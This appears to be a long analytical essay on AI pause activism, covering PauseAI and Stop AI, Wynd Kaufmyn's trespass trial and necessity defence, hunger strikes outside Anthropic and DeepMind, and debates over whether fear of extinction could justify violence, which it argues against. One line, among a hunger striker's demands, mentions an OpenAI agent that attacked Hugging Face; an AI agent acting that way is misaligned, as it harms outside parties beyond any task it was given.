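The protesters who marched in March wanted each chief executive to promise to pause if all the other major labs did the same, with independent auditors checking that the labs complied. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, which protesters had asked him for the previous September. Stop The AI Race therefore aimed the march at Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI".

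Promising a joint pause gives no rival an advantage, so a lab that says it wants to slow down but can't because of its rivals would find a refusal awkward to explain. The London marchers had similarly asked executives to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI called a first step towards binding international regulation.

As Sloan noticed, Anthropic came close to making the promise in its June post on self-improvement, but it added the condition that systems for checking compliance must exist first. No such systems existed, so the statement committed Anthropic to very little beyond research on verification.

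This is roughly why other campaigners find the demand too weak. Labs could make the promise and keep training new models while they wait for the last holdout. Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder, joined the march but takes a harder line. He told Futurism that "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing" because, he said, they are knowingly endangering his family and everyone else. If he is right, a company's duty to stop does not depend on what its competitors do.

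PauseAI's leaders doubt the conditional promise for a more practical reason. They think some companies and governments are reckless enough to risk everyone's lives and will never stop voluntarily, so the pause must eventually be a treaty that binds them. The promise can still help if somebody then sets up inspections, because a government considering such a treaty would find it easier to act if the companies had already said they could accept one.

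### Respect or shame

Campaigners also disagree about how to treat the people inside the labs. After the attacks on Altman's home, PauseAI argued in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that citizens, politicians and the industry should talk to each other, and that many developers feel trapped in a race they cannot stop. Some developers have become allies. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked in deep learning for about ten years, and many of its staff and volunteers come from the industry.

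PauseAI says it rejects personal attacks because it considers them unethical, not because they fail to serve its goals. This goes further than its protest code, which gives a strategic reason.

The contrary view is that human survival matters more than sparing people's feelings, and that politeness hides how serious the accusation is. If the labs are consciously risking everyone's lives, as Reichstadter says, treating their staff as well-meaning colleagues makes the work look respectable. Shame could make the jobs less attractive, and the labs depend on a small number of researchers who are hard to replace. Expressing social disapproval is also legal.

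PauseAI could argue the opposite from the same facts. Researchers who are hard to replace are also valuable as whistleblowers, and someone who expects abuse from protesters has less reason to talk to them. Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI UK more supporters in a fortnight than years of protests had. But nobody has shown that kindness from protesters led him to resign, and shame might also lead a researcher to leave.

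The two sides are closer than they sound. PauseAI's rules prohibit derogatory remarks about people, but not the claim that a company has no right to endanger the public, and Reichstadter's own words were directed at companies. The disagreement is over whether to blame individuals, for instance by saying that an engineer did wrong by taking the job. The case for blaming executives, who choose what the lab builds, is stronger than the case for blaming junior employees.

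### Too small or too alarming

Critics of lawful protest say both that nobody notices it and that it frightens people for no good reason.

PauseAI UK's growth figures support the complaint about size. The group says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and it imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. Even starting from the 1,000 people reported in November 2026, that march is about ten doublings away, or nearly six years. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* calculated that at this rate the group would also need about six years to reach its goal of 10,000 dedicated volunteers. Many of the marchers expect the decisive developments in AI much sooner than that.

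PauseAI replies that growth will not be steady. In its scenario, a serious but survivable AI disaster brings huge numbers of people out to protest, and the job until then is to have organisers ready. Miller told Transformer that February's march would look "tiny compared to what comes next", and events in November partly supported his prediction. But a strategy that waits for a disaster could fail, because the disaster might not come in time or might not be survivable.

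Money is another limit. PauseAI's international organisation had spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, and warned that its funds would run out in October. Its leaders see this small budget as proof of how much they could do with more. A sceptical donor might infer that the people who know the field best had considered protest and preferred other approaches.

The other complaint often comes from people who do not share the fear. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026), by a writer for the conservative site HotAir, mocked a small September protest for its custom T-shirts and robots. Even Sloan, who enjoyed the July march, wondered who had paid for the marching band. Other sceptics suspected that the warnings of extinction were a marketing ploy by the industry. Miller told Foot that the suspicion was "totally understandable",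 but that many leading scientists take the risk seriously and that he wished it were a hoax.

PauseAI responds to the charge of panic mostly through how it presents itself, saying that its members are not "so-called doomers" and that a pause is achievable. This seems to work on some people who meet them. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, about one of PauseAI's training conferences, describes the group's strategy and messages as more reasonable than expected. Someone who had attended two of its protests reported only friendly reactions from passers-by, apart from an occasional sarcastic "good luck with that!" Both accounts come from sympathetic observers, and experiments on protest give a better idea of how strangers respond.

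Protesters can stay calm and follow a code of conduct, but their message is still frightening. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who paused her astrophysics degree to campaign, told Huck that she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years and that she cries about it a few times a week. PauseAI has promised not to "sugarcoat" its message, and people would have little reason to march if they thought the danger was mild.

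## The case for nonviolent law-breaking and hunger strikes

Rehman believes AI could end humanity within two years, yet she volunteers for a group that would not let her block a door. Pho's report of 2 December 2026 is about this gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their reluctance to take drastic action. The gap is not necessarily hypocrisy, because someone can think a disaster is close and still doubt that getting arrested would help prevent it. Stop AI thinks it would help, and its members have acted on that belief at the doors of two companies and in a San Francisco courtroom.

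### Why Stop AI breaks the law

Stop AI's first argument is that treaties take years and that it expects the labs to finish first. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how campaigners come to this view. Researchers raise the alarm, and an industry that profits from the technology ignores them. Campaigners then march, and when that fails too, some of them obstruct the places they think are causing the harm. Reichstadter has also given up on the authorities that a lawful campaign would appeal to. At the end of his 2025 hunger strike, he called the world's governments "corrupt and inept", according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

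The group also argues that it is defending itself. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, one member claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives and denied that OpenAI was a legitimate business. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who helped block Anthropic's entrance in November 2026, told reporters the building was "a crime scene", according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). If she is right, blocking the door is like standing between an attacker and a victim. But a few people at a door can hold up a company for a few hours at most, and its engineers can work from home, so the blockades have to work mainly through the people who see or hear about them.

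Some of Stop AI's supporters call Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who went to jail for a blockade, the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks's arrest in 1955, for refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, set off a boycott that lasted more than a year and ended with the desegregation of the city's buses. The comparison suggests that a few committed people who accept punishment can move a much larger number who already agree with them to act. It is weaker in other ways, since Parks broke the rule she was protesting and Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law. Parks also had the support of tens of thousands of bus passengers who could stop paying fares. About 20 people came to a Stop AI press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes most of the group's events as poorly attended.

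Accepting punishment is also supposed to show that protesters mean what they say. Some people suspect that talk of extinction is industry marketing, but that is harder to believe of a pensioner who goes to jail over it. Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences" and mostly cared about getting the message out. Holdo (2026), who has written a book on the responsibility to disrupt, makes a broader argument in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that does not depend on her being right about superintelligence. He defends her refusal to move as something many people feel every citizen should be doing. That defence would also cover people blocking doors for causes Holdo dislikes, so it needs a limit, and Stop AI offers nonviolence as that limit.

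A blockade puts pressure on several groups at once. Managers must either tolerate the obstruction or have the police carry protesters away in front of cameras. Employees have to get past people who think their work could kill everyone. Arrests lead to charges, and at trial the defendants can call witnesses and address a jury. Reporters may cover any of this.

A hunger strike relies on embarrassment, which grows as the striker weakens, rather than on obstruction and a court case. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), Callender said it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to go 40 days or more. Strikers also hope to reach staff. Trazzi's statement outside Google DeepMind, in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, called on employees as well as managers to do everything in their power to stop the race.

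### The OpenAI blockades

Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. Kaufmyn went to jail for the protest on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Police officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

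That day was a Saturday, when presumably few people were at work. The protest did almost nothing to interrupt AI research, but it was an effective way to get into court. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner with misdemeanours, and the group began to plan a trial at which, it wrote on social media, "a jury of normal people" would consider the threat of extinction.

Sam Altman was to be the main witness. Investigators from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office tried to serve him with a subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal, the office said in Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. On 3 November 2025, one of them climbed onto the stage of the Sydney Goldstein Theater, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. A security official took the papers before they reached Altman, and the audience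 jeered as others led the investigator away. The office confirmed that the investigator was theirs and said the service was lawful (SFGATE, *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*, 2025). The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* explains that in California, service can be valid even if the person refuses to touch the document.

The stunt got far more attention than the blockade had. Stop AI treated it as proof that the blockades had worked, since without them there would have been no criminal case and no subpoena. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that a judge then left it to the trial judge to decide whether Altman had to testify. In December the court quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued, but that depended on whether the judge would allow a necessity defence.

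### The necessity defence

Civil disobedience usually involves admitting the offence and accepting the punishment. A defendant who pleads necessity instead argues that breaking the law was justified and that the jury should acquit. Kaufmyn was prepared to do both, pleading necessity first and going to jail if that failed.

California's standard jury instructions list six things the defendant must show, each of them more likely than not:

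1. **She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.** Extinction is obviously harm enough. The difficulty is the emergency, which normally means harm that is about to happen. Nobody expected OpenAI to destroy the world that weekend. Stop AI would say that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come years before the disaster itself, which is a reasonable point about risk, but courts have mostly had attackers and fires in mind.
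2. **She had no adequate legal alternative.** The police had just offered her one, a few feet away. She could also have lobbied or marched, as other groups were doing. Her best answer is that legal methods were available but not adequate, since none of them had stopped the labs.
3. **Her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid.** This is easy for her if the danger is real. A chained door could be a hazard in a fire, but it is hardly comparable to extinction.
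4. **She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.** Her willingness to go to jail is decent evidence of sincerity.
5. **A reasonable person would have believed so too.** Altman could have been useful here. Kaufmyn had cited his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and a jury might accept that fear is reasonable when the head of the company shares it. But the reasonable person has to believe that chaining this door was necessary to prevent the harm, and OpenAI could simply cut the chain.
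6. **She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.** Kaufmyn does not build AI.

A judge can keep the defence from the jury if there is too little evidence for any one of these. Altman's testimony might not have saved the defence even if the court had forced him to appear, because it would have done little to address the sidewalk or how briefly a padlock lasts.

Federal courts are stricter. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled out the necessity defense for "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law they don't object to in order to protest something else, partly because citizens can always petition Congress. The ruling does not bind judges in state cases like Kaufmyn's, though they could easily find its reasoning persuasive.

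### The verdict

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Kirchner had missed a hearing in November 2025, after the group expelled him, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest. Police had taken Reichstadter to jail, alleging that he had returned to OpenAI despite a judge's order to stay away. Before her trial, Kaufmyn guessed that it would last about ten days if the judge allowed a necessity defence and less if not.

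The jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and failing to disperse. The jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, according to the Israeli site ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026). It is unclear whether the judge let them consider necessity as a formal defence. The district attorney's summary of the evidence covers the chain, the sidewalk and the refusal to move, but does not mention necessity or Altman.

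The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said that the jury had rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Max Tegmark of FLI thought it absurd to jail a 69-year-old for nonviolent protest while chief executives who say their products may cause extinction go free. His complaint is as much about the law as the verdict, because the jury was deciding a trespass case and no law forbade what OpenAI was doing.

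Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had expected about 30 days. She got 14 days and would probably serve seven (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed*). She surrendered on 14 August 2026, the morning after her 69th birthday, after arranging coffee and doughnuts for a send-off at the courthouse (Shugerman, 2026, *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*). She was probably the first person anywhere jailed for protesting against AI, according to *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*.

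The case did not give Stop AI what it most wanted, a jury's judgement on the risk of extinction. It did better as publicity, though only at the end. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to send a reporter to the press conference on the day Kaufmyn first appeared for trial, while her surrender made news as far away as Israel. That fits the idea that people pay attention when someone accepts punishment. But a story about the first person jailed for protesting against AI is partly about the novelty, and the second person will presumably get less coverage.

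### Four hunger strikes

Reichstadter delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, then began a fast outside Anthropic around the start of September 2025. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. By the time The San Francisco Standard published *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he had been fasting for two weeks and others had begun fasting too. He took only vitamins and electrolytes. He stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body "was beginning to shut down". Several national and technology outlets had covered the protest, but Amodei never replied.

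Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, joined Reichstadter's hunger strike from London, sitting outside Google DeepMind, where Denys Sheremet later joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week, having nearly fainted twice, and Sheremet continued for longer. Their demand was much smaller than Reichstadter's. They asked Demis Hassabis to publicly make the same conditional promise that Trazzi's marchers later wanted from other labs. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for a demand that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. According to Trazzi, a close colleague passed the letter to Hassabis.

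DeepMind did not respond at the time. Hassabis's remark at Davos four months later is the closest any of the hunger strikes has come to getting what it asked for. It is weak evidence that the strike worked, because Hassabis may have held that view all along, and saying he was open to a pause when asked is less than the public commitment Trazzi wanted. Still, the strikers had made a specific request of Hassabis and he later said something close to it, whereas Reichstadter got nothing after asking Amodei to renounce his company's main business.

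In September 2026 Reichstadter held another hunger strike, this time at San Francisco City Hall, which put pressure on a government instead of a company.

Callender, who began his fast outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, has a more unusual set of terms. He listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them came true, TechSpot reported. Anthropic could satisfy two of them alone:

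- It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Besides instrumental convergence, the text would cover how long researchers have discussed extinction, and it would tell users about the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face.
- It could halt all its AI research and training, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

Governments could meet two more of Callender's conditions for stopping, one by ratifying a treaty that halts AI development and the other by using the executive powers of California or the federal government to stop recursive self-improvement within the US. The other four have little to do with persuading anyone. Callender would stop if he found a better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition, or if somebody developed a credible new theory of decision-making by agents. He would also stop if basic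 services broke down for more than three days, or if his health fell below limits he has set in advance.

These terms make the strike safer but less threatening, since Anthropic can wait until Callender reaches his health limits. The warning label is his cleverest demand because Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". He is in effect asking it to tell customers roughly the same thing. If Anthropic agreed, he would take the same demand to OpenAI. Davis reported that another protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and that several people skipped Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity. Callender was still fasting on 2 December.

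### The arrests at Anthropic on 19 November 2026

Four days before Callender's strike, Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest public offering on record, and more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Around noon, dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway. Private security guards failed to talk them into leaving, and at about 2.30 p.m. the police arrested four people, dragging at least one away. A police lieutenant told Pho that all four, including Reichstadter, would be released with a ticket and a court date.

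It is not entirely clear who organised the action, and Focal News refers to the organisers without naming them. Stop AI seems the most likely organiser of the blockade, since its co-founder was among those arrested, the crowd chanted its name, and its members kept walking around the building with signs after the police had cleared the door. The rally also drew people from outside the group, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and the AI researcher David Krueger, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told reporters that governments should now forbid the work.

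Police in New York arrested at least four more people that day for rushing the entrance of the Nasdaq exchange's building in Times Square. The New York protest had different aims from the other one that day. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) connects it to Stop Funding Billionaires, a group worried that ordinary people's pensions would absorb the losses if AI shares collapsed. One of those arrested also objected to military and immigration uses of AI and to the water that data centres consume. Fear of extinction is no longer the only reason people block the doors of AI companies. Over the summer, more than 30 student activists had occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office to protest about jobs, water and political influence. Police arrested 13 of them.

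### Objections from people who share the fear

Many of the sharpest critics of these tactics agree with the strikers about AI. They say a hunger strike cannot force a company to do anything. A government is responsible for keeping a prisoner alive when he refuses food, but Anthropic has no such responsibility for a man on the pavement. The company also has a good reason not to give in, since a concession to one striker would invite others. Trazzi told Dazed "That's the goal" when asked whether more people might put their bodies or freedom on the line.

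The strikers can reply that they are trying to shame the companies, not force them. Shaming only works with an audience, and a commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the strike had one beyond people who already agreed. The commenter suspected that its hidden purpose was to show loyalty to other radicals. Press coverage of the strike did reach the general public, but it is unclear whether it changed anyone's mind.

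The same commenter called the strike self-harm, reported the post to the moderators and wanted the forum to stop making such behaviour visible, in case others copied it for attention. The worry about imitation has some basis, because Trazzi and Sheremet followed Reichstadter. Another critic was less hostile to sacrifice but wanted people to work out carefully how it would help before risking their lives. This critic argued that if most people who share your values think your sacrifice is pointless, you have probably made a mistake. One person defending the strikes answered that fasts of this length were fairly safe, which is more plausible for a few days on water and electrolytes than for Reichstadter's 30 days.

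Another reply was that effective altruists had dismissed hunger strikes too quickly, without strong evidence that they fail. This is fair, but it does not show that hunger strikes work, and someone planning to fast for a month probably needs a better reason than a lack of evidence against it.

Critics also disliked that hunger strikes make villains of the people in charge, since a strike implies that an executive who refuses the demands is to blame if the striker suffers. One supporter responded by asking whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing something wrong, particularly when the wrong is "causing human extinction".

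Protesters who chain a lab's door and call the office a crime scene could also alienate potential whistleblowers inside, as personal abuse could. Stop AI can answer that sympathetic employees have been inside the labs for years and the labs have continued their work. Krueger, whose nonprofit Evitable is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, has compared the companies to someone holding a gun to everybody's head. If that comparison is accurate, it is not a high priority to avoid upsetting their staff.

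Coxon's presence at the November rally suggests that blockades do not repel every insider, although he had already left Anthropic, and his attendance does not show that he approved of everyone blocking the doorway. The objection applies more strongly to the protester who took over the stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025. A blockade at least inconveniences the company that Stop AI wants to close, but many people in the conference audience already shared Stop AI's fears, and some might have donated to it.

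## Whether belief in extinction could justify violence

David Krueger has compared AI companies to someone holding a gun to everybody's head. Most people think it is right to use force against a gunman if nothing else will stop him, even when he is aiming at strangers. If the labs are about to kill everyone, violence against the people who run them looks like the same defence of others on a much larger scale. Yet every group that has taken a public position on violence rejects it. Some critics conclude that campaigners can't really believe what they say about extinction. Others think that they do believe it, and that sooner or later one of them will act on that belief violently.

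In *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, a LessWrong user politely asked why the taboo existed when violence seemed to be "the logical conclusion of their worldview". The user's definition of violence included both physical harm and other ways of disrupting AI research. Stop AI also counts attacks on property as violence, which is sensible because such attacks can injure people and the public rarely makes fine distinctions about them.

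One person who answered the question had never met anyone who sincerely argued that belief in extinction justifies violence, and had only heard people say that somebody else's views implied it. nablatheta, in *Terrorism is bad actually*, puts the share of people who raise the argument in good faith at "approximately 0%". That is a little too reassuring, because at least one person inside the movement seems to have gone some way towards accepting the argument. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that the Stop AI co-founder who abandoned nonviolence had said that almost anything he did was justifiable, because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing on earth.

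### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four premises:

1. If the labs carry on, AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Violence against the people building it would make that less likely.
3. No lawful or nonviolent method would work as well.
4. When all of this is true, it is morally permissible to harm these particular people.

The charge of insincerity assumes that anyone who thinks extinction is likely would turn to violence. But somebody can be nearly certain of extinction and still think that an attack would fail, that a treaty is possible, or that killing is wrong. One reply on LessWrong drew a comparison with vegans. Many vegans think factory farming is an atrocity, and the same reasoning could seem to call for violence against farmers, but hardly anyone thinks peaceful vegans are insincere. People who have fasted for 30 days or gone to jail have given much better evidence of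 their beliefs than an attack on a stranger would.

The moral premise is also harder to defend than the comparison with a gunman suggests. A gunman knows he is about to kill, and stopping him ends the danger. A typical engineer at a lab contributes a small part of a danger that would remain if she left, and she may sincerely think she is making AI safer. A chief executive bears more responsibility, but the company can replace him too. If harming someone would not remove the threat, the harm is hard to call defence. Kaufmyn's plea of necessity faced much the same difficulty in a case over a padlock, and violence against a person would need a far stronger justification.

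### Torres and the size of the stakes

The philosopher Émile Torres spent about ten years promoting longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism that gives great weight to the very distant future, before turning against it. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), Torres warned that a worldview becomes dangerous when it combines a utopian future of almost infinite value with broadly utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by the total good they produce. Torres argued that true believers could then excuse nearly anything that protects the utopia.

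Torres borrows an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström in which the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. If the president believes the future could hold 10 quadrillion lives (an illustrative figure), a one-in-a-million chance of losing them counts as 10 billion expected deaths. That is far more than the population of Germany, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might order a nuclear attack on the whole country.

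The example is about a state, but Torres also worried about individuals. Someone had leaked Torres the minutes of an invitation-only AI safety workshop held in Berkeley in late 2022. The minutes listed killing all AI researchers as a "strategy". Torres admitted it was unclear how serious anyone was, and a similar entry ended in "lol". The participants noted that such proposals could be "harmful for AI governance". Because that objection is about reputation, it is not very reassuring, and it probably supports Torres's worry better than the joke does.

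The protest groups don't need to appeal to a utopia to argue that billions of lives are at stake, since 8 billion people are already alive. Torres's concern still applies to them, because any cause meant to save billions of lives can make a single victim seem unimportant.

### When higher stakes make violence worse

Huge stakes can overwhelm ordinary scruples, but they do not tell anyone which way to act. A simple formula shows why:

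Expected benefit of an attack = (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *L* − *H*

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of catastrophe if nobody attacks, *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability if somebody does, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, and *H* is the harm the attack does directly to its victims and to everyone it frightens. If the attack raises the probability of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged, the result is negative for every value of *L*. When the probability rises, a larger *L* makes the result worse. If the attack lowers the probability, a large enough *L* will outweigh *H*.

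Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the world has a 20% chance of agreeing to a treaty to stop superintelligence. The chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is 10% with a treaty and 60% without one. An attack then disrupts one lab. Its rivals carry on, hire its staff and buy its chips, so the delay lowers the risk without a treaty only from 60% to 59.5%. Politicians also avoid the cause because they now associate it with terrorism.

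| Case | Chance of a treaty | Chance of catastrophe without a treaty | Overall chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths, compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20% | 60% | 50.0% | n/a |
| Attack without backlash | 20% | 59.5% | 49.6% | 32 million fewer |
| Attack with backlash | 15% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 166 million more |

The last column leaves out the attack's own victims. With these numbers, an attack that made a treaty one percentage point less likely would do more harm than good.

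Different assumptions can reverse the result. If the attack cut the danger without a treaty to 55%, it would reduce the overall danger even with the same backlash. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the example can't prove that violence would backfire, but it does show how much a defender of violence would have to know: how quickly rivals would fill the gap, how governments would react, and how much the extra time would help. The person making those estimates would probably be desperate and would have nobody to check them with.

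*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a LessWrong post, sets out the strategic case against violence in most detail. Its most important argument is that China's government, which tolerates no violence by private groups, would likely refuse to deal with any movement linked to violence. That could end any chance of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Executives who feared for their lives might also speed up AI development, hoping that better technology would make them safe. Labs could cite security when they cancelled outside audits or punished whistleblowers. One of the answers on LessWrong used an analogy with the Troubles in Northern Ireland to argue that if the dispute over AI became a violent conflict, each side would build AI for war and stop caring whether it was safe.

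*Rejecting Violence* also answers people who think that humanity is almost certainly doomed and has nothing to lose. It argues that even a small rise in the chance of extinction, from 98% to 99%, would halve the chance of survival.

Most of these predictions are guesses, though sensible ones. A commenter objected that such a post gets poor feedback because people who favour terrorism are unlikely to come forward to correct it. The writer agreed, and said that an AI system, asked to criticise the post, had suggested adding the best case for violence. The writer had left it out, fearing that readers would quote it out of context or take it for the post's real message. Another commenter thought that a violent faction would keep itself separate from the mainstream, as radical environmental groups had, and would do the mainstream little harm. But separation doesn't seem to protect a movement much.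 The man accused of attacking Altman's home belonged to neither PauseAI nor Stop AI, yet both had to explain themselves.

### Yudkowsky's case for law

Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on 13 April 2026, three days after that attack. He starts by conceding that law rests on force. The state may eventually shoot someone who refuses to pay taxes, refuses to pay the fine and then tries to escape from jail. But a well-run state announces its rules in advance and leaves alone anyone who follows them. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban on superintelligence to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

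A researcher can't know which job or opinion will make her a target of private violence, or who will choose the next target. Yudkowsky thinks this unpredictability is what people ordinarily mean by "violence", and why they feel safer around someone who calls for a law than around someone who calls for attacks in the street.

His second argument is that private violence could not stop superintelligence. An AI trained in Iceland could kill people in California, so a ban has to work everywhere. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind tomorrow, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips. Campaigners against coal can close one power station and leave the world slightly cooler, but on Yudkowsky's view, closing 5% of AI research would save nobody and only slightly delay everyone's death.

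He compares violence in this situation to killing puppies because your child has cancer. However sure you are of the diagnosis, killing puppies won't cure the cancer. One commenter thought the comparison would not reach the people who most needed it, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI. An attacker may reason crudely that removing him would gain time. The commenter suggested comparing it instead to killing smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from coming back.

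The history of nuclear weapons is a better comparison. In 1945 many people expected that if every country acquired these weapons, somebody would eventually use them. They built a coalition and eventually an international system that slowed the spread of the weapons, with help from the United States and the Soviet Union despite their hostility to each other. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were worried. Commenters pointed out that this progress came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Terrorism would not solve that problem, though it is a serious one for anyone who thinks the first AI catastrophe will cause human extinction.

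Yudkowsky also mocks a related argument, which he attributes to people who dismiss the danger, that belief in extinction must be false because it could lead someone to violence. Whether a superintelligent machine would kill people depends on the machine, not on what frightened people might do about it.

Yudkowsky is less convincing when he tells young readers that supporters of faster AI taunt them for being peaceful because those supporters would benefit from violence. People also taunt for fun, and they can be wrong about what would help them. According to one commenter, a post Yudkowsky quoted was a joke making the same point he was.

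His distinction between state and private force has exceptions too. One commenter cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules it accused the king of breaking. Another, who lives in Russia, described laws so broad that everybody breaks them. The government there can therefore punish anyone it likes, and people cannot avoid the state's force by trying to obey the law.

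A terrorist group could also publish rules and promise to spare everyone who obeyed them. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that force must come from a short list of sources, because people can learn the rules of their city and country but not those of every group that thinks its cause justifies killing.

### The sentence about airstrikes

Critics doubt that Yudkowsky is the right person to draw this distinction because of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article he published in TIME in March 2023, about a week after FLI's letter. Yudkowsky thought the letter's proposed six-month pause was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. If a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, he wrote, the others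 should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary.

Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* and complained that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his own plan could start. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Perkins accused him of calling for "literal nuclear strikes" and predicted that such messages would lead to terrorism.

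Torres noted that Yudkowsky had proposed only conventional strikes, but asked what difference that made if a nuclear war followed. Torres also quoted Yudkowsky's reply, three days after the article, to somebody who asked how many people could die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky said that enough people should survive to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare". Torres calculated that this would permit more than 8 billion deaths.

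A LessWrong post, *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, collects Yudkowsky's answers from that time. He says he was describing the risk that a nuclear power would retaliate after losing a data centre to a conventional strike, not proposing to use nuclear weapons first. He thinks it is essential to be blunt about this because wars start when one country misjudges what another will fight over. He also says that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein taught him to admit openly that politics rests on force, and that critics were punishing him for doing so.

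The text supports Yudkowsky on the main point, since the sentence describes what governments should do under a policy announced in advance and doesn't invite individuals to attack anything. He was less careful in an earlier podcast, where he imagined a finished treaty enforced with nuclear weapons, a remark he later withdrew and apologised for. After the attack on Altman's home, John Alioto, an AI engineer, debated Shapira in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Alioto argued that the TIME article was violent rhetoric, which Shapira flatly denied.

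A better objection is that the proposed strike might not be lawful. In 2026 Yudkowsky described it as enforcing a treaty against someone who defied the ban, but the 2023 article applied it to countries that had never signed. He has acknowledged that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, who thought Israel had been right, replied that the airstrike broke international law and that no treaty had authorised it. The UN Security Council could in principle authorise a strike on a data centre, but any permanent member could veto this. Without that authorisation, the force Yudkowsky proposed would be predictable and avoidable but not clearly lawful.

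### Reasons that would hold even if violence worked

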